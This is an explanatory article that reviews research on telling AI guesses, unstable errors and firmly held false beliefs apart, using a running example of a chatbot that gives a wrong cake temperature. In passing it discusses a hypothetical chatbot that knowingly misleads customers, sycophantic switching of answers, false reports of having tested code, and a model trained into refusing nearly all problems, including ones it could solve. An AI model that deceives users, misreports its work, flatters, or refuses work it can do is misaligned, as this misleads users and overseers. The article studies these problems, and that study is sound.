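"Delusion" has a technical definition too. *Delusions of Large Language Models* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) defines it as a wrong answer in which the model has more confidence than it has, on average, in its correct answers to the same set of questions. If that average is 0.8, a wrong answer with a confidence of 0.85 is a delusion, and one with 0.75 is an ordinary hallucination. The same answer could therefore change category if it were part of a different set of questions, or if confidence were measured differently. On one set of trivia questions, between 20.8% and 77.8% of a model's errors were delusions, depending on how confidence was measured.

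A delusion in the clinical sense must also resist correction, which high confidence doesn't guarantee. Someone can be certain that Sydney is the capital of Australia and change her mind as soon as she sees an atlas. Xu and colleagues tested how well what they call delusions withstood attempts at correction, but their definition doesn't require such resistance.

Marín (2026), in *A Geometric Taxonomy of Hallucination in LLMs*, defines confabulation by what the answer says. An answer is a confabulation if it falls outside the range of plausible replies to the question, for example because it mentions an invented institution. Answering "Sydney" when the correct answer is another city would not be a confabulation, because a city is the right kind of answer. To collect examples of false answers, Marín had someone without expertise answer 212 questions from memory. One answer described the gene-editing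 tool CRISPR-Cas9 as a way to correct protein folding. Marín calls this method provoked confabulation, after the clinical term for a false account that a question prompts. But a person who writes down whatever comes to mind probably knows she is guessing, and if so, Hirstein would not say she confabulates.

The table applies these definitions to two models that have each answered the cake question many times in many wordings. One always gives 450°F, with no expression of doubt, while the other gives 350°F on some runs and 450°F on others.

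| Source and term | Definition | Always 450°F | Sometimes 350°F, sometimes 450°F |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alansari and Luqman, "hallucination" | Fluent text that is inaccurate or unsupported | Yes | Yes, when it says 450°F |
| De Boer and colleagues, "confabulation" | A plausible fabrication without intent to deceive | No, if it learned 450°F from bad data | Yes, if it is filling a gap |
| Farquhar and colleagues, "confabulation" | A wrong answer that varies arbitrarily | No | Yes |
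| Kim and colleagues, "confabulation" | An error that persists through every rewording, with no expression of doubt | Yes | No, a semantic illusion |
| Marín, "confabulation" | An answer outside the range of plausible replies | No | No |
| Xu and colleagues, "delusion" | A wrong answer with more confidence than the average correct one | Probably | Depends on how they measure confidence |

A reader told only that a model "confabulated" can't tell which of these two models the writer meant. Reporting the test and its result, such as "it answered 450°F in all ten wordings", is more informative. Two plainer terms are enough for most purposes. An *unstable error* is a wrong answer that changes when the question is repeated or reworded, and a *stable error* is a wrong answer that stays the same. An unstable error is poor evidence of a false belief. A stable error is better evidence but not proof,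 because the oven seller's chatbot could tell every customer 450°F, however they put the question, and still take the right answer to be 350°F.

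## Finding out which kind of error a model has made

Six tests help show whether a wrong answer is stable and whether it reflects a belief. A tester can ask again, reword the question, offer "I don't know" as an option, measure the model's confidence, present contrary evidence, and compare the output with a source or log. Each result has more than one possible cause, so it helps to run the same test on a few questions the model answers correctly, for comparison.

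### Ask again

The simplest test is to ask the model the same question in several new conversations. If it keeps giving the same wrong answer, the error is unlikely to be due to chance.

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, took wrong answers from nine models of different sizes and had the same model answer each question 15 more times. They called an error self-consistent if all 15 answers meant the same as the original. Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors than smaller ones but about as many self-consistent ones, so self-consistent errors were a larger share of their mistakes. Different models seldom share these errors. The much larger Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error in only 9.6% of the cases where Qwen2.5 14B made a self-consistent one. Asking a second model is therefore a simple way to notice a self-consistent error, though it doesn't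 show what the first model believes.

Agreement is weaker evidence when a model reasons before it answers. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, used Qwen3 models, which can run with reasoning on or off from the same weights. He drew eight answers to each of 1,171 problems, mostly in mathematics and science, and calculated the probability that two wrong answers to one problem coincide:

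C = Σₐ nₐ(nₐ − 1) / [n(n − 1)]

Here n is the number of wrong answers and nₐ is the number that give the particular answer a. If five of eight answers about the cake are wrong, and three of those are 450°F, one is 375°F and one is 400°F, then C is (3 × 2)/(5 × 4), or 0.3. Turning reasoning on raised C in all ten comparisons. C rose from 0.30 to 0.49 for the larger model on one set of mathematics problems. Since the weights were identical, a false belief stored in only one version can't explain the extra agreement. More likely, the reasoning tends to go wrong in the same way each time.

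The new conversation matters because asking "Are you sure?" in the old one tests how a model responds to doubt. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) cites research finding that this challenge makes chat models drop a correct answer on 10 to 80% of questions, depending on the model and the wording.

### Reword the question

Kim and colleagues, whose three labels for wrong answers appeared in the previous section, base them on asking again with different wordings, instructions and settings for randomness. Plainer names than theirs will avoid the confusion over "confabulation":

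- *Recoverable* (their "semantic illusion"): at least one new answer is right.
- *Unsure* ("expressed uncertainty"): none is right, but the model declines or expresses doubt at least once.
- *Persistent* ("confabulation"): all are wrong, and the model never expresses doubt.

The researchers wrote 30 rewordings of each question with the help of a language model and checked that none hinted at the answer. On average, a rewording left the probability of the correct answer almost unchanged.

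To find out how many rewordings a tester needs, the researchers drew smaller sets from the 30 and compared the resulting labels with those from the full set. With about ten rewordings, agreement reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.8, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Further rewordings changed few labels. An extra rewording can reveal a correct answer but can't cancel one the model has already given, so the share of persistent errors is an upper limit on how often the right answer is out of reach.

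Ten rewordings are enough to describe a large set of questions, but they are less reliable for judging one answer. For Llama's typical recoverable error, only 13% of the rewordings produced the right answer. If each rewording had an independent 13% chance of doing so, all ten would fail about 25% of the time (0.87¹⁰), and all 30 would fail less than 2% of the time if 30 were used. Someone who has to judge a single important error should use 30.

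A correct answer can also be luck. If a model picks at random from six plausible oven temperatures, it will give the correct one, 350°F, at least once in ten tries 84% of the time, and the error will look recoverable although the model was guessing. Conversely, *Inside-Out* (2025) describes questions on which a probe ranked the correct answer above the wrong ones, but the model practically never produced it in 1,000 attempts. So an error that persists through every rewording doesn't prove that the model lacks the right answer.

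### Invite "I don't know"

Kim and colleagues labelled their questions twice. The first time, every instruction asked only for an answer. The second time, they added an instruction to give the most likely answer but to say "I don't know" if uncertain. The table gives each label's share of the wrongly answered questions, using ten rewordings.

| Label | Answer-only instructions | With the invitation added |
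|---|---|---|
| Persistent | 36% | 4% |
| Recoverable | 62% | 64% |
| Unsure | 2% | 32% |

About nine in ten of the persistent errors may have been guesses that the models made only because the instructions required an answer.

The best support for this reading comes from experiments on what makes a model abstain. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) first measured GPT-4o's confidence in its answers to multiple-choice questions, then repeated the questions with an option to abstain. The model's earlier confidence predicted whether it would abstain far better than the question's difficulty did. They also altered the activations of a smaller model, Gemma 3 27B, along a direction that separated confident answers from doubtful ones. The model abstained 66.5% of the time when they shifted its activations furthest towards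 doubt, and 7.0% of the time when they shifted them furthest towards confidence. So a model that says it doesn't know is often reporting something about its internal state.

But there are at least five other reasons why persistent errors could fall from 36% to 4%.

The first is the labelling rule, which classes an error as "unsure" if the model expresses doubt even once. Ten rewordings at five randomness settings produce 50 replies, so a model with an independent 5% chance of declining each time would decline at least once 92% of the time. A single refusal would move the error to the "unsure" row even if the model confidently said 450°F in the other 49 replies.

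Models may also be responding to how the prompt words the option to abstain. In *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, Moon (2026) told 12 versions of small open models to abstain unless their answer had at least a 75% chance of being correct. They abstained on 20% of questions. When Moon added the line "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'", they abstained on 91%. With that line in place, raising the stated threshold from 50% to 90% should have made them much more cautious, but it changed the abstention rate by less than one percentage point. One model declined 483 of 500 questions, though it had answered about a third of those correctly when it was not allowed to abstain.

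Giving a model the option to abstain also removes correct answers. In *Not One Belief*, Tran (2026) gave Qwen2.5 7B this option on questions where it had given the same wrong answer twice. It abstained on 94% of them, but also on 62% of the questions it had twice answered correctly. In Kumaran and colleagues' experiment, GPT-4o's correct answers fell from 63.7% to 30.0% of all questions once it could abstain. Kim and colleagues' labels cover only questions that a model got wrong at first, so we can't tell from them how many correct answers the option to abstain would have removed.

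A model may also decline to give an answer that it thinks is probably right. Kumaran and colleagues estimate that GPT-4o was as likely to abstain as to answer when its confidence was about 77%, given a prompt that told it that it was "better to be safe than sorry". Under these conditions, a model with a credence of 0.7 that cakes bake at 450°F would usually have abstained, even though it thought the claim was probably true.

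Finally, abstention may depend on what a model has learned about itself. In *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them* (2026), models trained to regard themselves as incompetent said "I don't know" about 7 to 16 percentage points more often than models trained to regard themselves as competent. The training concerned the models' own abilities, not the subjects of the questions.

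The fall from 36% to 4% therefore shows that models rarely assert these errors under every instruction, but not how many of the errors were guesses. If declining to answer meant having no belief, Tran's model would have no belief about most of the things it reliably gets right. That is possible for a small model, but it is at least as plausible that the invitation to decline makes the model decline more often in general. The difference between 94% and 62% is more informative than either figure because it suggests that the model was somewhat less committed to its errors than to its correct answers. A tester who wants to call a particular error a guess should look for that kind of difference and count how often the model declines, not just check whether it ever does.

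### Measure the model's confidence

A confident wrong answer looks more like a belief than a hesitant one does, but there are several ways to measure confidence. Researchers can ask the model to state its confidence as a percentage, take the probability of the words in its answer, show it the answer and take the probability it assigns to "true", or train a probe on its activations.

Tran followed all four measures through the same conversations with Qwen2.5 7B and got different results from them. The stated percentage fell as the user kept talking, even when the model's accuracy was steady or rising. The probability of the words often rose over the same turns. The probe's reading rose both when the model kept a wrong answer and when it switched to the right one, though this pattern did not hold in most of the other models. The probability of "true" hardly moved unless the user argued for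 a wrong answer. Anyone who reports that a model was "90% confident" should therefore say how they measured it.

The same measure can indicate opposite things in the same model. In one model that Althoubi tested, an answer whose words had a high probability was more likely to be correct when reasoning was off, but more likely to be wrong when reasoning was on.

A model's bias toward one answer can hide what it has worked out. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) describes a very small model that had to judge whether conclusions followed from their premises. It always said yes, so it was right half the time. Its preference for "yes" over "no" was usually stronger when the conclusion did follow, and requiring a stronger preference before counting the answer as yes raised its accuracy to 81%. Someone who read only its answers might have concluded that it held a false belief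 about every invalid argument.

Confidence in one answer also means little without a comparison, such as the one in Xu and colleagues' definition of a delusion.

### How 14 methods handled the three kinds of error

Many published methods for detecting or correcting hallucinations use signs of uncertainty like these. Kim and colleagues tested 14 methods on Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B, with short factual questions from two public collections. This table gives average results for the methods based on uncertainty.

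| Result | Persistent | Recoverable | Unsure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors missed, answer-only labels | 34.2% | 35.6% | 22.9% |
| Errors missed, labels with the invitation | 50.4% | 35.9% | 30.8% |
| Flagged errors corrected, answer-only labels | 3.9% | 29.5% | 0.0% |

The methods were best at detecting errors the model had already expressed doubt about, where a reader needs the least help. They missed half of the persistent errors that remained after the invitation, which are the best candidates for firm false beliefs. The methods varied so much that small differences in the first two rows mean little. The gap in correction rates is much clearer, at 29.5% against 3.9%. Both figures are shares of the errors a method flagged, so the share of all errors corrected was lower.

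Methods that rely on the model's stated uncertainty were the best at detecting unsure answers and the worst at detecting persistent errors, which contain no words of doubt. Methods that compare several sampled answers, such as semantic entropy, were the best at correcting recoverable errors. Among the uncertainty signals, those taken from activations were the best at both detecting and correcting persistent errors.

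Methods that add outside knowledge corrected about 20% of the persistent errors they flagged, while methods that intervene during or after generation without outside knowledge corrected almost none. 20% is still low for methods meant to supply missing facts, and Kim and colleagues suspect that the added material often lacked the relevant fact. Tran's results fit this explanation. A sentence retrieved from a document corrected 67 to 76% of the repeated errors when it contained the right answer, but a sentence without the answer corrected at most 12% by Tran's main scoring method.

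Kim and colleagues picked out persistent errors for surviving every rewording, so one might object that these errors resist correction by definition. They reply that the methods were given only the original question, and that the gap also appears in methods that use no rewording. This is a fair answer, but persistent errors may also come from questions that are harder for any method.

The two models are small by current standards. Short trivia questions are also much simpler than medical advice or a long programming task, so the results may not carry over to either. Each label applies only to one model under one set of conditions, so an error labelled persistent in one study could be labelled recoverable in another that tried more wordings. Stronger models may also respond differently to an invitation to abstain. Moon notes that four frontier models in earlier work by Kalai and colleagues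 abstained more as the stated threshold rose, which the small models did not.

### Supply contrary evidence

A belief should yield to evidence but not to mere pressure. In practice, it is difficult to tell a reason from a suggestion.

When Tran told Qwen2.5 7B the correct answer, the model corrected between 75 and 95% of the errors it had repeated, depending on the phrasing. It also gave up many correct answers when the user stated a plausible wrong one. Saying "I think that's wrong" without offering an alternative corrected almost nothing. The model seems to have been adopting whatever answer the user supplied, so its corrections may not show that it had never really believed the errors.

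Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, found a related pattern in four much stronger models, two from OpenAI and two from Anthropic. They took multiple-choice questions that the models answered correctly and added a claim supporting a wrong option. The models often switched to that option. They switched more often when the claim came from an expert or a reference work than when it came from the user, and more often still when the source was said to have a better record of accuracy. Someone who changed their beliefs according to how reliable a source seemed would do the same. Telling the models that only an independent grader, not the user, would see the answer made little difference, so trying to please the user probably doesn't explain most of the effect.

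Sticking to an answer is also ambiguous evidence of what a model believes. In a test where half of the suggested answers were correct, Claude Opus 5 adopted a user's suggestion 21% of the time and Claude Sonnet 5 did so 78% of the time. When the suggestion came from a source described as trustworthy, Opus 5 still adopted it only 27% of the time, compared with 98% for Sonnet 5. Opus 5's low rates reflect a general reluctance to change its answers, not necessarily firmer beliefs or better judgment.

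The remedy is to give the model the same kind of evidence against something it gets right. If a forged cookbook page changes its correct answers as easily as a real one changes its error, the test has measured how readily the model accepts what cookbooks say. A difference between the two would be evidence about the error itself. *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers* (2026) reports such a difference, with models giving way to pressure more often when their original answer was wrong.

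### Compare the statement with its source or log

When a model makes an error about a document in its context or about its own work, a tester can check the record. If the chatbot gives a recipe's oven temperature as 450°F and the recipe gives 350°F, the chatbot has misreported its source. If the recipe does give 450°F, the report is accurate and the error is in the recipe. When a model reports that it tested a program, a log of its commands can show whether it did, but not whether a false report was a lie.

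Someone has to compare the content, because similar wording can hide a wrong figure. Marín studied automatic checks that represent each text as a list of numbers, called an embedding. Texts about similar things have embeddings that point in similar directions. One of his measures divides the angle between the answer and the question by the angle between the answer and the source. It averaged 1.18 for answers that used their source and 0.91 for answers that did not, so it can help detect when a model ignored the source. But Marín argues that such a measure can't distinguish "Sydney" from "Canberra" as the capital of Australia, because the two answers are alike in everything except truth. "Bake at 450°F" and "bake at 350°F" would pose the same problem.

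### Diagnosing the 450°F answer

Suppose a tester hears that a chatbot has told a customer to bake a cake at 450°F. She has access to the model without its usual instructions, and to the documents that its developers used for further training. For comparison she uses a fact that the model gets right, that chicken is safe to eat at an internal temperature of 165°F. These results are invented:

| Test | Cake | Chicken |
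|---|---|---|
| Ask in 15 new conversations, without the usual instructions | 450°F every time | 165°F every time |
| Use 30 rewordings, some of which ask for Celsius or a full recipe | 450°F or 232°C every time | 165°F or 74°C every time |
| Invite "I don't know" in 30 more conversations | Declines 8 times | Declines 7 times |
| Ask for a percentage | 90% | 92% |
| Show a cookbook page with a different figure | Switches to the page's 350°F | Switches to the page's 145°F, which is wrong |
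| Check the context and the training documents | No mention in the context, but many documents say 450°F | No mention in the context, and the documents say 165°F |

The first two rows make the lucky draw of case (c) very unlikely. They also rule out the false statement in case (b) and the television chef in case (d), since both need special instructions. The answer in Celsius shows that the model is not just repeating the token "450".

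In the next three tests, the model treats the false cake temperature almost the same way as the true chicken temperature, so she has found no sign that it holds the false figure less firmly. The cake results alone might have suggested a weak belief, since the model sometimes declines, admits some doubt and gives way to a single page. If it had declined 27 times about the cake and still only seven times about the chicken, she should suspect that 450°F was a default guess, even though it never varied in the first two tests.

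The training documents support case (a) but don't rule out case (e), the oven seller's model, which might give every questioner the same wrong answer. So the tester also has the model program an oven for the staff's own cake, the task suggested earlier for exposing such a lie. If the model sets the oven to 350°F, that is good evidence it was misleading customers. A false belief is the best explanation of everything in the table if it chooses 450°F instead.

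## Correcting and overseeing answers the model is guessing at

If the chatbot in that example had answered 450°F in one conversation, 375°F in another and 400°F in a third, the tester would have found no settled belief to correct. The chatbot's error would have been giving any figure. To prevent such errors, someone has to supply the missing fact or get the chatbot to indicate that it doesn't have it.

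### Why models guess

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. The real date is in autumn. A model that answers like this may sensibly have a low credence in every date. If so, it has no false belief about the birthday, and its only mistake is to assert a date anyway.

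Kalai and colleagues argue that guessing starts in the first stage of training, when a model learns to imitate text. Nothing about a name indicates a birthday, so the model can know only the birthdays it has read. To estimate how many it has missed, they use an idea of Alan Turing's: the chance that the next item will be new is roughly the share of items in the sample that appear exactly once. If 20% of the birthday facts in the training text appear once, then about 20% of the birthdays the model has to produce will belong to people whose birthdays it never read. A good imitator of the text gives dates for them too, and nearly all of those dates are wrong. For a model trained on N such facts, they prove that, with a probability of at least 99%,

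error rate ≥ s − 2/364 − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here s is the share of facts that appear once, 364 is the number of wrong dates for each person, and δ measures how badly calibrated the model's probabilities are. If s is 20%, there are 100 million facts and the model is perfectly calibrated, it must be wrong at least 18% of the time.

Kalai and Santosh Vempala had proved a simpler version in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), which left out users' questions and the option of answering "I don't know." *Innovation* (2026) points out that a "fact" in that earlier framework is whatever the source documents contain. The model in case (a) would therefore not count as hallucinating when it repeats 450°F from its false documents. The theory explains how models fill gaps, so false beliefs learned from bad text need a separate explanation.

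The proof also doesn't show that guessing is inevitable. A program with a fixed list of answers and a calculator could say "I don't know" to everything else and never make anything up, though it would imitate text poorly. Later training could therefore teach a model to stop guessing, and Kalai and colleagues argue that it often hasn't because of the tests developers use. Of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine marked answers as right or wrong and gave no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth gave partial credit at most. Under right-or-wrong marking, a randomly guessed birthday has one chance in 365 of earning a point, while "I don't know" has none. Their argument is about incentives, and they ran no experiment to measure how much of the guessing the tests cause.

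### When a name seems familiar

Researchers at Anthropic found part of the mechanism behind such guesses in one model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. According to a review of their 2025 paper, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, the model tends by default to treat the person in a question as unfamiliar and decline to answer. Features that respond to well-known names, such as Michael Jordan's, switch this tendency off. That works well if the model has the fact the user is asking for. But the name of the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, for example, may be familiar enough to switch off the refusal even when the model lacks the particular fact, and the model then guesses.

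*Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando et al., 2024) had found similar features in Google's small Gemma 2 model. By changing the model's activations along the directions of these features, the researchers could make it refuse questions about things it knew, or invent details about things it did not know and would otherwise have declined to discuss. They found the features in the model before its chat training, yet the same features controlled refusals afterwards. Chat training had apparently taught the model to use an existing signal of familiarity to decide when to refuse.

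A model can be familiar with a subject and still get facts about it wrong, though. *Entity recognition feature steering in Gemma 2 2B* reports that the model confidently placed the Eiffel Tower in Dubai when prompted in Arabic. Changing the familiarity features affected this wrong answer too. So a tester who asks only about invented people will probably overestimate how reliably a model declines. It's better to include obscure questions about famous people as well.

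### Measuring how much the answers disagree

Outsiders usually can't see these features, but they can ask a question repeatedly and measure how much the answers vary. The standard measure of variety is entropy, which Claude Shannon introduced in 1948. Applied directly to text it gives silly results, because "350°F" and "Set the oven to 350 degrees Fahrenheit" count as different answers. In 2023 Lorenz Kuhn, Yarin Gal and Sebastian Farquhar proposed grouping answers by meaning first, and called the result semantic entropy. Farquhar and colleagues developed it the following year into a detector for the arbitrary errors they call confabulations. The simplest version has four steps:

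1. Ask the model the same question several times, in separate runs.
2. Put two answers in the same group if each implies the other. A second language model can judge this.
3. Calculate the share of answers in each group, p₁, p₂ and so on.
4. Calculate H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ.

Suppose someone asks ten times for the oven temperature for an obscure regional pastry. Four answers mean 375°F, three mean 400°F and three mean 350°F. Then

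H = −(0.4 ln 0.4 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.3 ln 0.3) ≈ 0.37 + 0.36 + 0.36 = 1.09

Entropy is measured in nats here because the formula uses natural logarithms. Ten answers split nine to one between two meanings give 0.33 nats, and ten answers with ten different meanings give 2.30. Ten differently worded answers that all mean 350°F give 0, but comparing them by wording would give 2.30 as well.

Ten answers of 450°F also give 0, whether or not 450°F is right. Farquhar acknowledged this limit in the University of Oxford's announcement (2024): "If an LLM makes consistent mistakes, this new method won't catch that." The method detects unstable errors, but it misses some when all the samples happen to agree, which Althoubi's results suggest is more likely when the model reasons first.

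High entropy can also occur without an error. If someone asks a model ten times to name an Italian bread, it may give six different answers that are all correct. When the answers conflict, the entropy doesn't show which one is right. Picking the most common answer helps only if the model produces the right one more often than any single wrong one. Even for the errors that Kim and colleagues could fix by rewording the question, rewording rarely produced the right answer, so the most common answer would often still be wrong.

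### Making wrong answers cost something

Detecting a guess after the fact is less useful than not getting one. Kalai and colleagues propose that tests should tell the model to answer only if it is more than t confident. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t). If the model's credence in its answer is p, its expected score for answering is

p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t)

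This is positive only when p is greater than t. At t = 0.75, a wrong answer loses 3 points. (The paper prints 2 in one place, but the formula gives 3.) If a model is 60% sure of the pastry's temperature, the expected score for answering is 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 points, so it should abstain. If it is 95% sure, the expected score is 0.95 − 0.05 × 3 = 0.8 points, so it should answer.

Now suppose the model is 95% confident in many answers, but only 40% of them are right. It will still give all of them, and it will average 0.4 − 0.6 × 3 = −1.4 points per answer. The test will reveal the problem, but the instruction won't help the model avoid it, because the model has no sign that it should withhold these answers.

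Some existing tests penalise errors without stating the size of the penalty. Kalai and colleagues argue that stating the threshold t is fairer, because a model that often abstains and one that often guesses can each score better under some hidden penalty. A model given the threshold can adjust to it. They suggest checking whether models do so by comparing accuracy and errors at several thresholds. Moon's small open models would fail this check, because they barely responded to the stated threshold.

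### Training models to abstain

Developers can also use such scores as rewards in training. A common scheme gives +1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. *TIAR* (2026) points out that this fixes the threshold at 50% however hard the questions are, and proposes a reward that changes with the model's success rate. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that adjusting the reward for "I don't know" directly controls the trade-off between accuracy and hallucination.

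That control can be very crude. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) describes training a model on school mathematics problems with a reward of 1 for a correct number, 0 for "I don't know" and a penalty for anything else. Before this training, the model abstained on 2% of problems and was right on about 70% of those it answered. With penalties of roughly 0.6 and 1.9, it still answered nearly everything. With a penalty of about 3, answering scores better on average than abstaining only if accuracy is above 75%. The model kept answering at this penalty too, because its accuracy passed 75% within 40 training steps. A penalty of about 9.4 raises the threshold to 90%. In two runs with that penalty, the model's accuracy reached 77% and 80% before it stopped answering. It ended up abstaining on at least 99% of new problems, including every one that it had originally solved in all eight attempts.

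A model that used its confidence well would have answered those easy problems under any of these penalties. This model seems to have learned whether answering scores better on average than not answering, rather than which problems it could solve. A developer who saw only that the model had stopped giving wrong answers might have considered the training a success.

Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) compared two approaches in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, using Qwen3-14B and factual questions. The first, changing the model itself by reinforcement learning, gave no consistent gain. The second left the model unchanged and trained a separate component to select which of its answers to release. On the trivia collection TriviaQA, a simple filter based on the model's confidence released answers to 20.2% of questions, and 23.0% of those answers were wrong. The trained selector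 released answers to 30.9% of questions, and 14.5% of those were wrong. For every 1,000 questions, that is roughly 264 right answers instead of 156, with about 45 wrong answers either way.

So the selector made the system more useful without making it riskier, but the system still withheld answers to more than two thirds of the questions. Terven and colleagues also say that reliable abstention across different sets of questions remains an unsolved problem.

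Incentives like these can get a model to act on doubts it already has. They can't supply the right temperature for the pastry, and a model that is wrongly 95% sure will keep answering. Penalties during training may teach it that a particular confident answer is wrong, or make it less sure about similar questions, but only where the graders have the right answer.

### How often current models guess

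The testing firm Artificial Analysis publishes regular figures on guessing. Its test, which it describes in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, covers business, law, health, software, science and the humanities. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*, it consists of 3,000 open questions, which each model answers once without tools. What the firm calls the hallucination rate is

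wrong answers / (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted)

The rate covers only the questions the model failed to answer correctly. A rate of 50% means that the model gave a wrong answer, instead of a partial one or none, on half of those questions, not that half of all its answers are wrong.

Rates differ widely among leading models. In October, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reported 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon, and 50% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. In November, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reported 59% for OpenAI's newer GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol.

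A low rate doesn't show that a model is reliable or knowledgeable. LFM3-1.7B, a tiny model, has one of the lowest rates, at 8%. Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest accuracy of any model, and its published scores imply a rate of about 57%. The table compares it with the two Gemini models. The last three columns show the score per 100 questions if a wrong answer loses 1, 3 or 9 points, which correspond to confidence targets of 50%, 75% and 90%. The first is the firm's own net score, and the other two follow from its figures.

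| Model | Right | Wrong | Hallucination rate | Cost 1 | Cost 3 | Cost 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | about 12% | about 57% | 67 | 43 | −29 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58% | about 4.6% | 11% | 54 | 44 | 17 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48% | about 2.1% | 4% | 46 | 42 | 29 |

Fable 5.2 is clearly the best of the three models if the penalty for a wrong answer is no larger than the reward for a right one. At a penalty of 3, the models are too close to rank, and at 9 the order reverses. Someone settling a pub quiz argument should therefore choose differently from someone looking up a drug dose. However, the models were not told about the higher penalties, and Fable 5.2 might have declined to answer more often if it had been.

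The formula counts a wrong answer the same way whether the model guessed or had firmly learned something false, although the firm describes the rate as a model's tendency to guess when it doesn't know the answer. Since each model answers each question only once, the results can't separate guesses from learned errors. Asking the missed questions ten more times would show how many of the wrong answers behind a model's 59% rate change between attempts.

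Even so, models have improved. *AA-Omniscience* (2025) reports that when Artificial Analysis launched the test in November 2025, all but three models were more likely to hallucinate than to answer correctly. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that OpenAI's hallucination rate on an older version of the test had fallen from 92% to 51% with GPT-6 Astra. The hallucination rate also counts for 5% of the firm's overall ranking of models, and accuracy on the same test counts for 10%. This is close to what Kalai and colleagues asked for, which was that widely watched rankings give some credit for admitting ignorance.

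### Catching guesses before anyone relies on them

A company that runs a chatbot can use the same signals to decide which answers to release. For questions where an error would matter, it can generate ten answers instead of one and measure their semantic entropy. This takes roughly ten times as much computing, plus the computing needed to compare the answers. Gal, a senior author of the method, called this "a small price to pay" where reliability matters, according to the University of Oxford. The extra computing would be wasted on a low-stakes question, such as one about baking a cake at home.

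The user should be able to see when the answers conflict. "I got 350, 375 and 400°F, so check a recipe" is more useful than a confident 375°F or a bare refusal. Kalai and colleagues also mention the option of leaving out the doubtful detail. A model that can't name the date of someone's birthday may still be right to say that it is in autumn, and a chatbot could say that the pastry needs a moderately hot oven, which all ten answers support.

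If the chatbot can search for a recipe, it should do so before answering. But search doesn't remove the reason to guess, because a model that finds nothing useful still gains by guessing on a test that gives no credit for answering "I don't know."

For more serious questions, such as a drug dose, the system can pass the case to a person. *Knowing When to Quit* (2026) describes a model that can stop partway through its reasoning and hand the question over instead of finishing an answer that is going badly. Its developers control how often it stops by setting the reward for stopping. The person who takes over needs the model's conflicting answers and a reliable source, because a single fluent answer could easily mislead them too.

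In an invented example, a chatbot gives 1,000 answers, of which 70 are unstable errors and 30 are stable ones. Resampling flags 60 of the unstable errors, along with 90 correct answers that happened to vary. Staff check these 150 answers and fix the 60 errors, which cuts the share of wrong answers from 10% to 4%. But 30 of the 40 remaining errors are stable, and they are among the answers that passed the resampling check. Staff should therefore also compare a random selection of the unflagged answers with an outside source, since asking the model again would produce the same errors.

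## Correcting and overseeing false beliefs the model holds firmly

Some stable errors pass a resampling check, such as the 450°F answer given by the model in case (a), whose developers trained it on false documents. Correcting such an error requires outside information, which can be supplied in the context or added by changing the weights.

### Asking a confident model to reconsider

Xu and colleagues call a wrong answer a delusion if the model's confidence in it exceeds its average confidence in correct answers, though "confident error" is a safer term. They tested whether models give up these errors less readily than other errors, using Qwen2.5, Llama and Mistral models with between 1.5 and 72 billion weights and factual questions from TriviaQA and Natural Questions.

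In one test, the models received an instruction to decline when unsure, in six versions ranging from mild to very strict. Under the strictest version, Llama 3.1 8B declined 69.7% of the TriviaQA questions on which it had made an ordinary error, but only 40.3% of those on which it had made a confident error.

The researchers also trained Llama on 10,000 questions after replacing its wrong answers with "I don't know". When these replacements made up half of the training data, the model declined to answer 91.3% of the questions where it had made ordinary errors and 72.7% of those where it had made confident ones. But it also declined 56.9% of all questions, about twice as many as it had originally got wrong, so it must have withheld many correct answers. In a third test, the researchers showed models their earlier answers and let them either revise or reply "I insist". The models gave that reply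 more often for confident errors.

These results are not very surprising, because a model that makes any use of its confidence will decline less often when its confidence is high, whether or not it is right. To show that confident errors are unusually persistent, a study would have to compare them with correct answers given with equal confidence. In practice, though, asking a model to think again still works worst on the errors it states most confidently.

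Xu and colleagues also studied how such errors form by training models on questions about fictional entities, some with false answers, so that nothing learned earlier could interfere. When the false answers to a question all agreed, confident errors rose quickly with the share of false data. When the false answers varied, the models still made mistakes but were less often confident in them. Case (a) matches the first condition, since every document about cakes gave the same wrong temperature. If the documents had disagreed, training would more probably have produced a model that guesses.

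### Retrieval and second opinions

Retrieval means giving the model relevant documents before it answers. Xu and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 8B 20 passages for each TriviaQA question. In a separate test, the model answered without passages, and they kept its answer only if enough of three other models gave the same one. The table shows the results as shares of all questions.

| Method | Right | Confident errors | Other errors |
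|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 69.3% | 7.3% | 21.5% |
| Retrieval | 88.2% | 2.6% | 6.9% |
| At least one other model agrees | 58.8% | 4.3% | 7.6% |
| All three other models agree | 31.1% | 1.2% | 1.5% |

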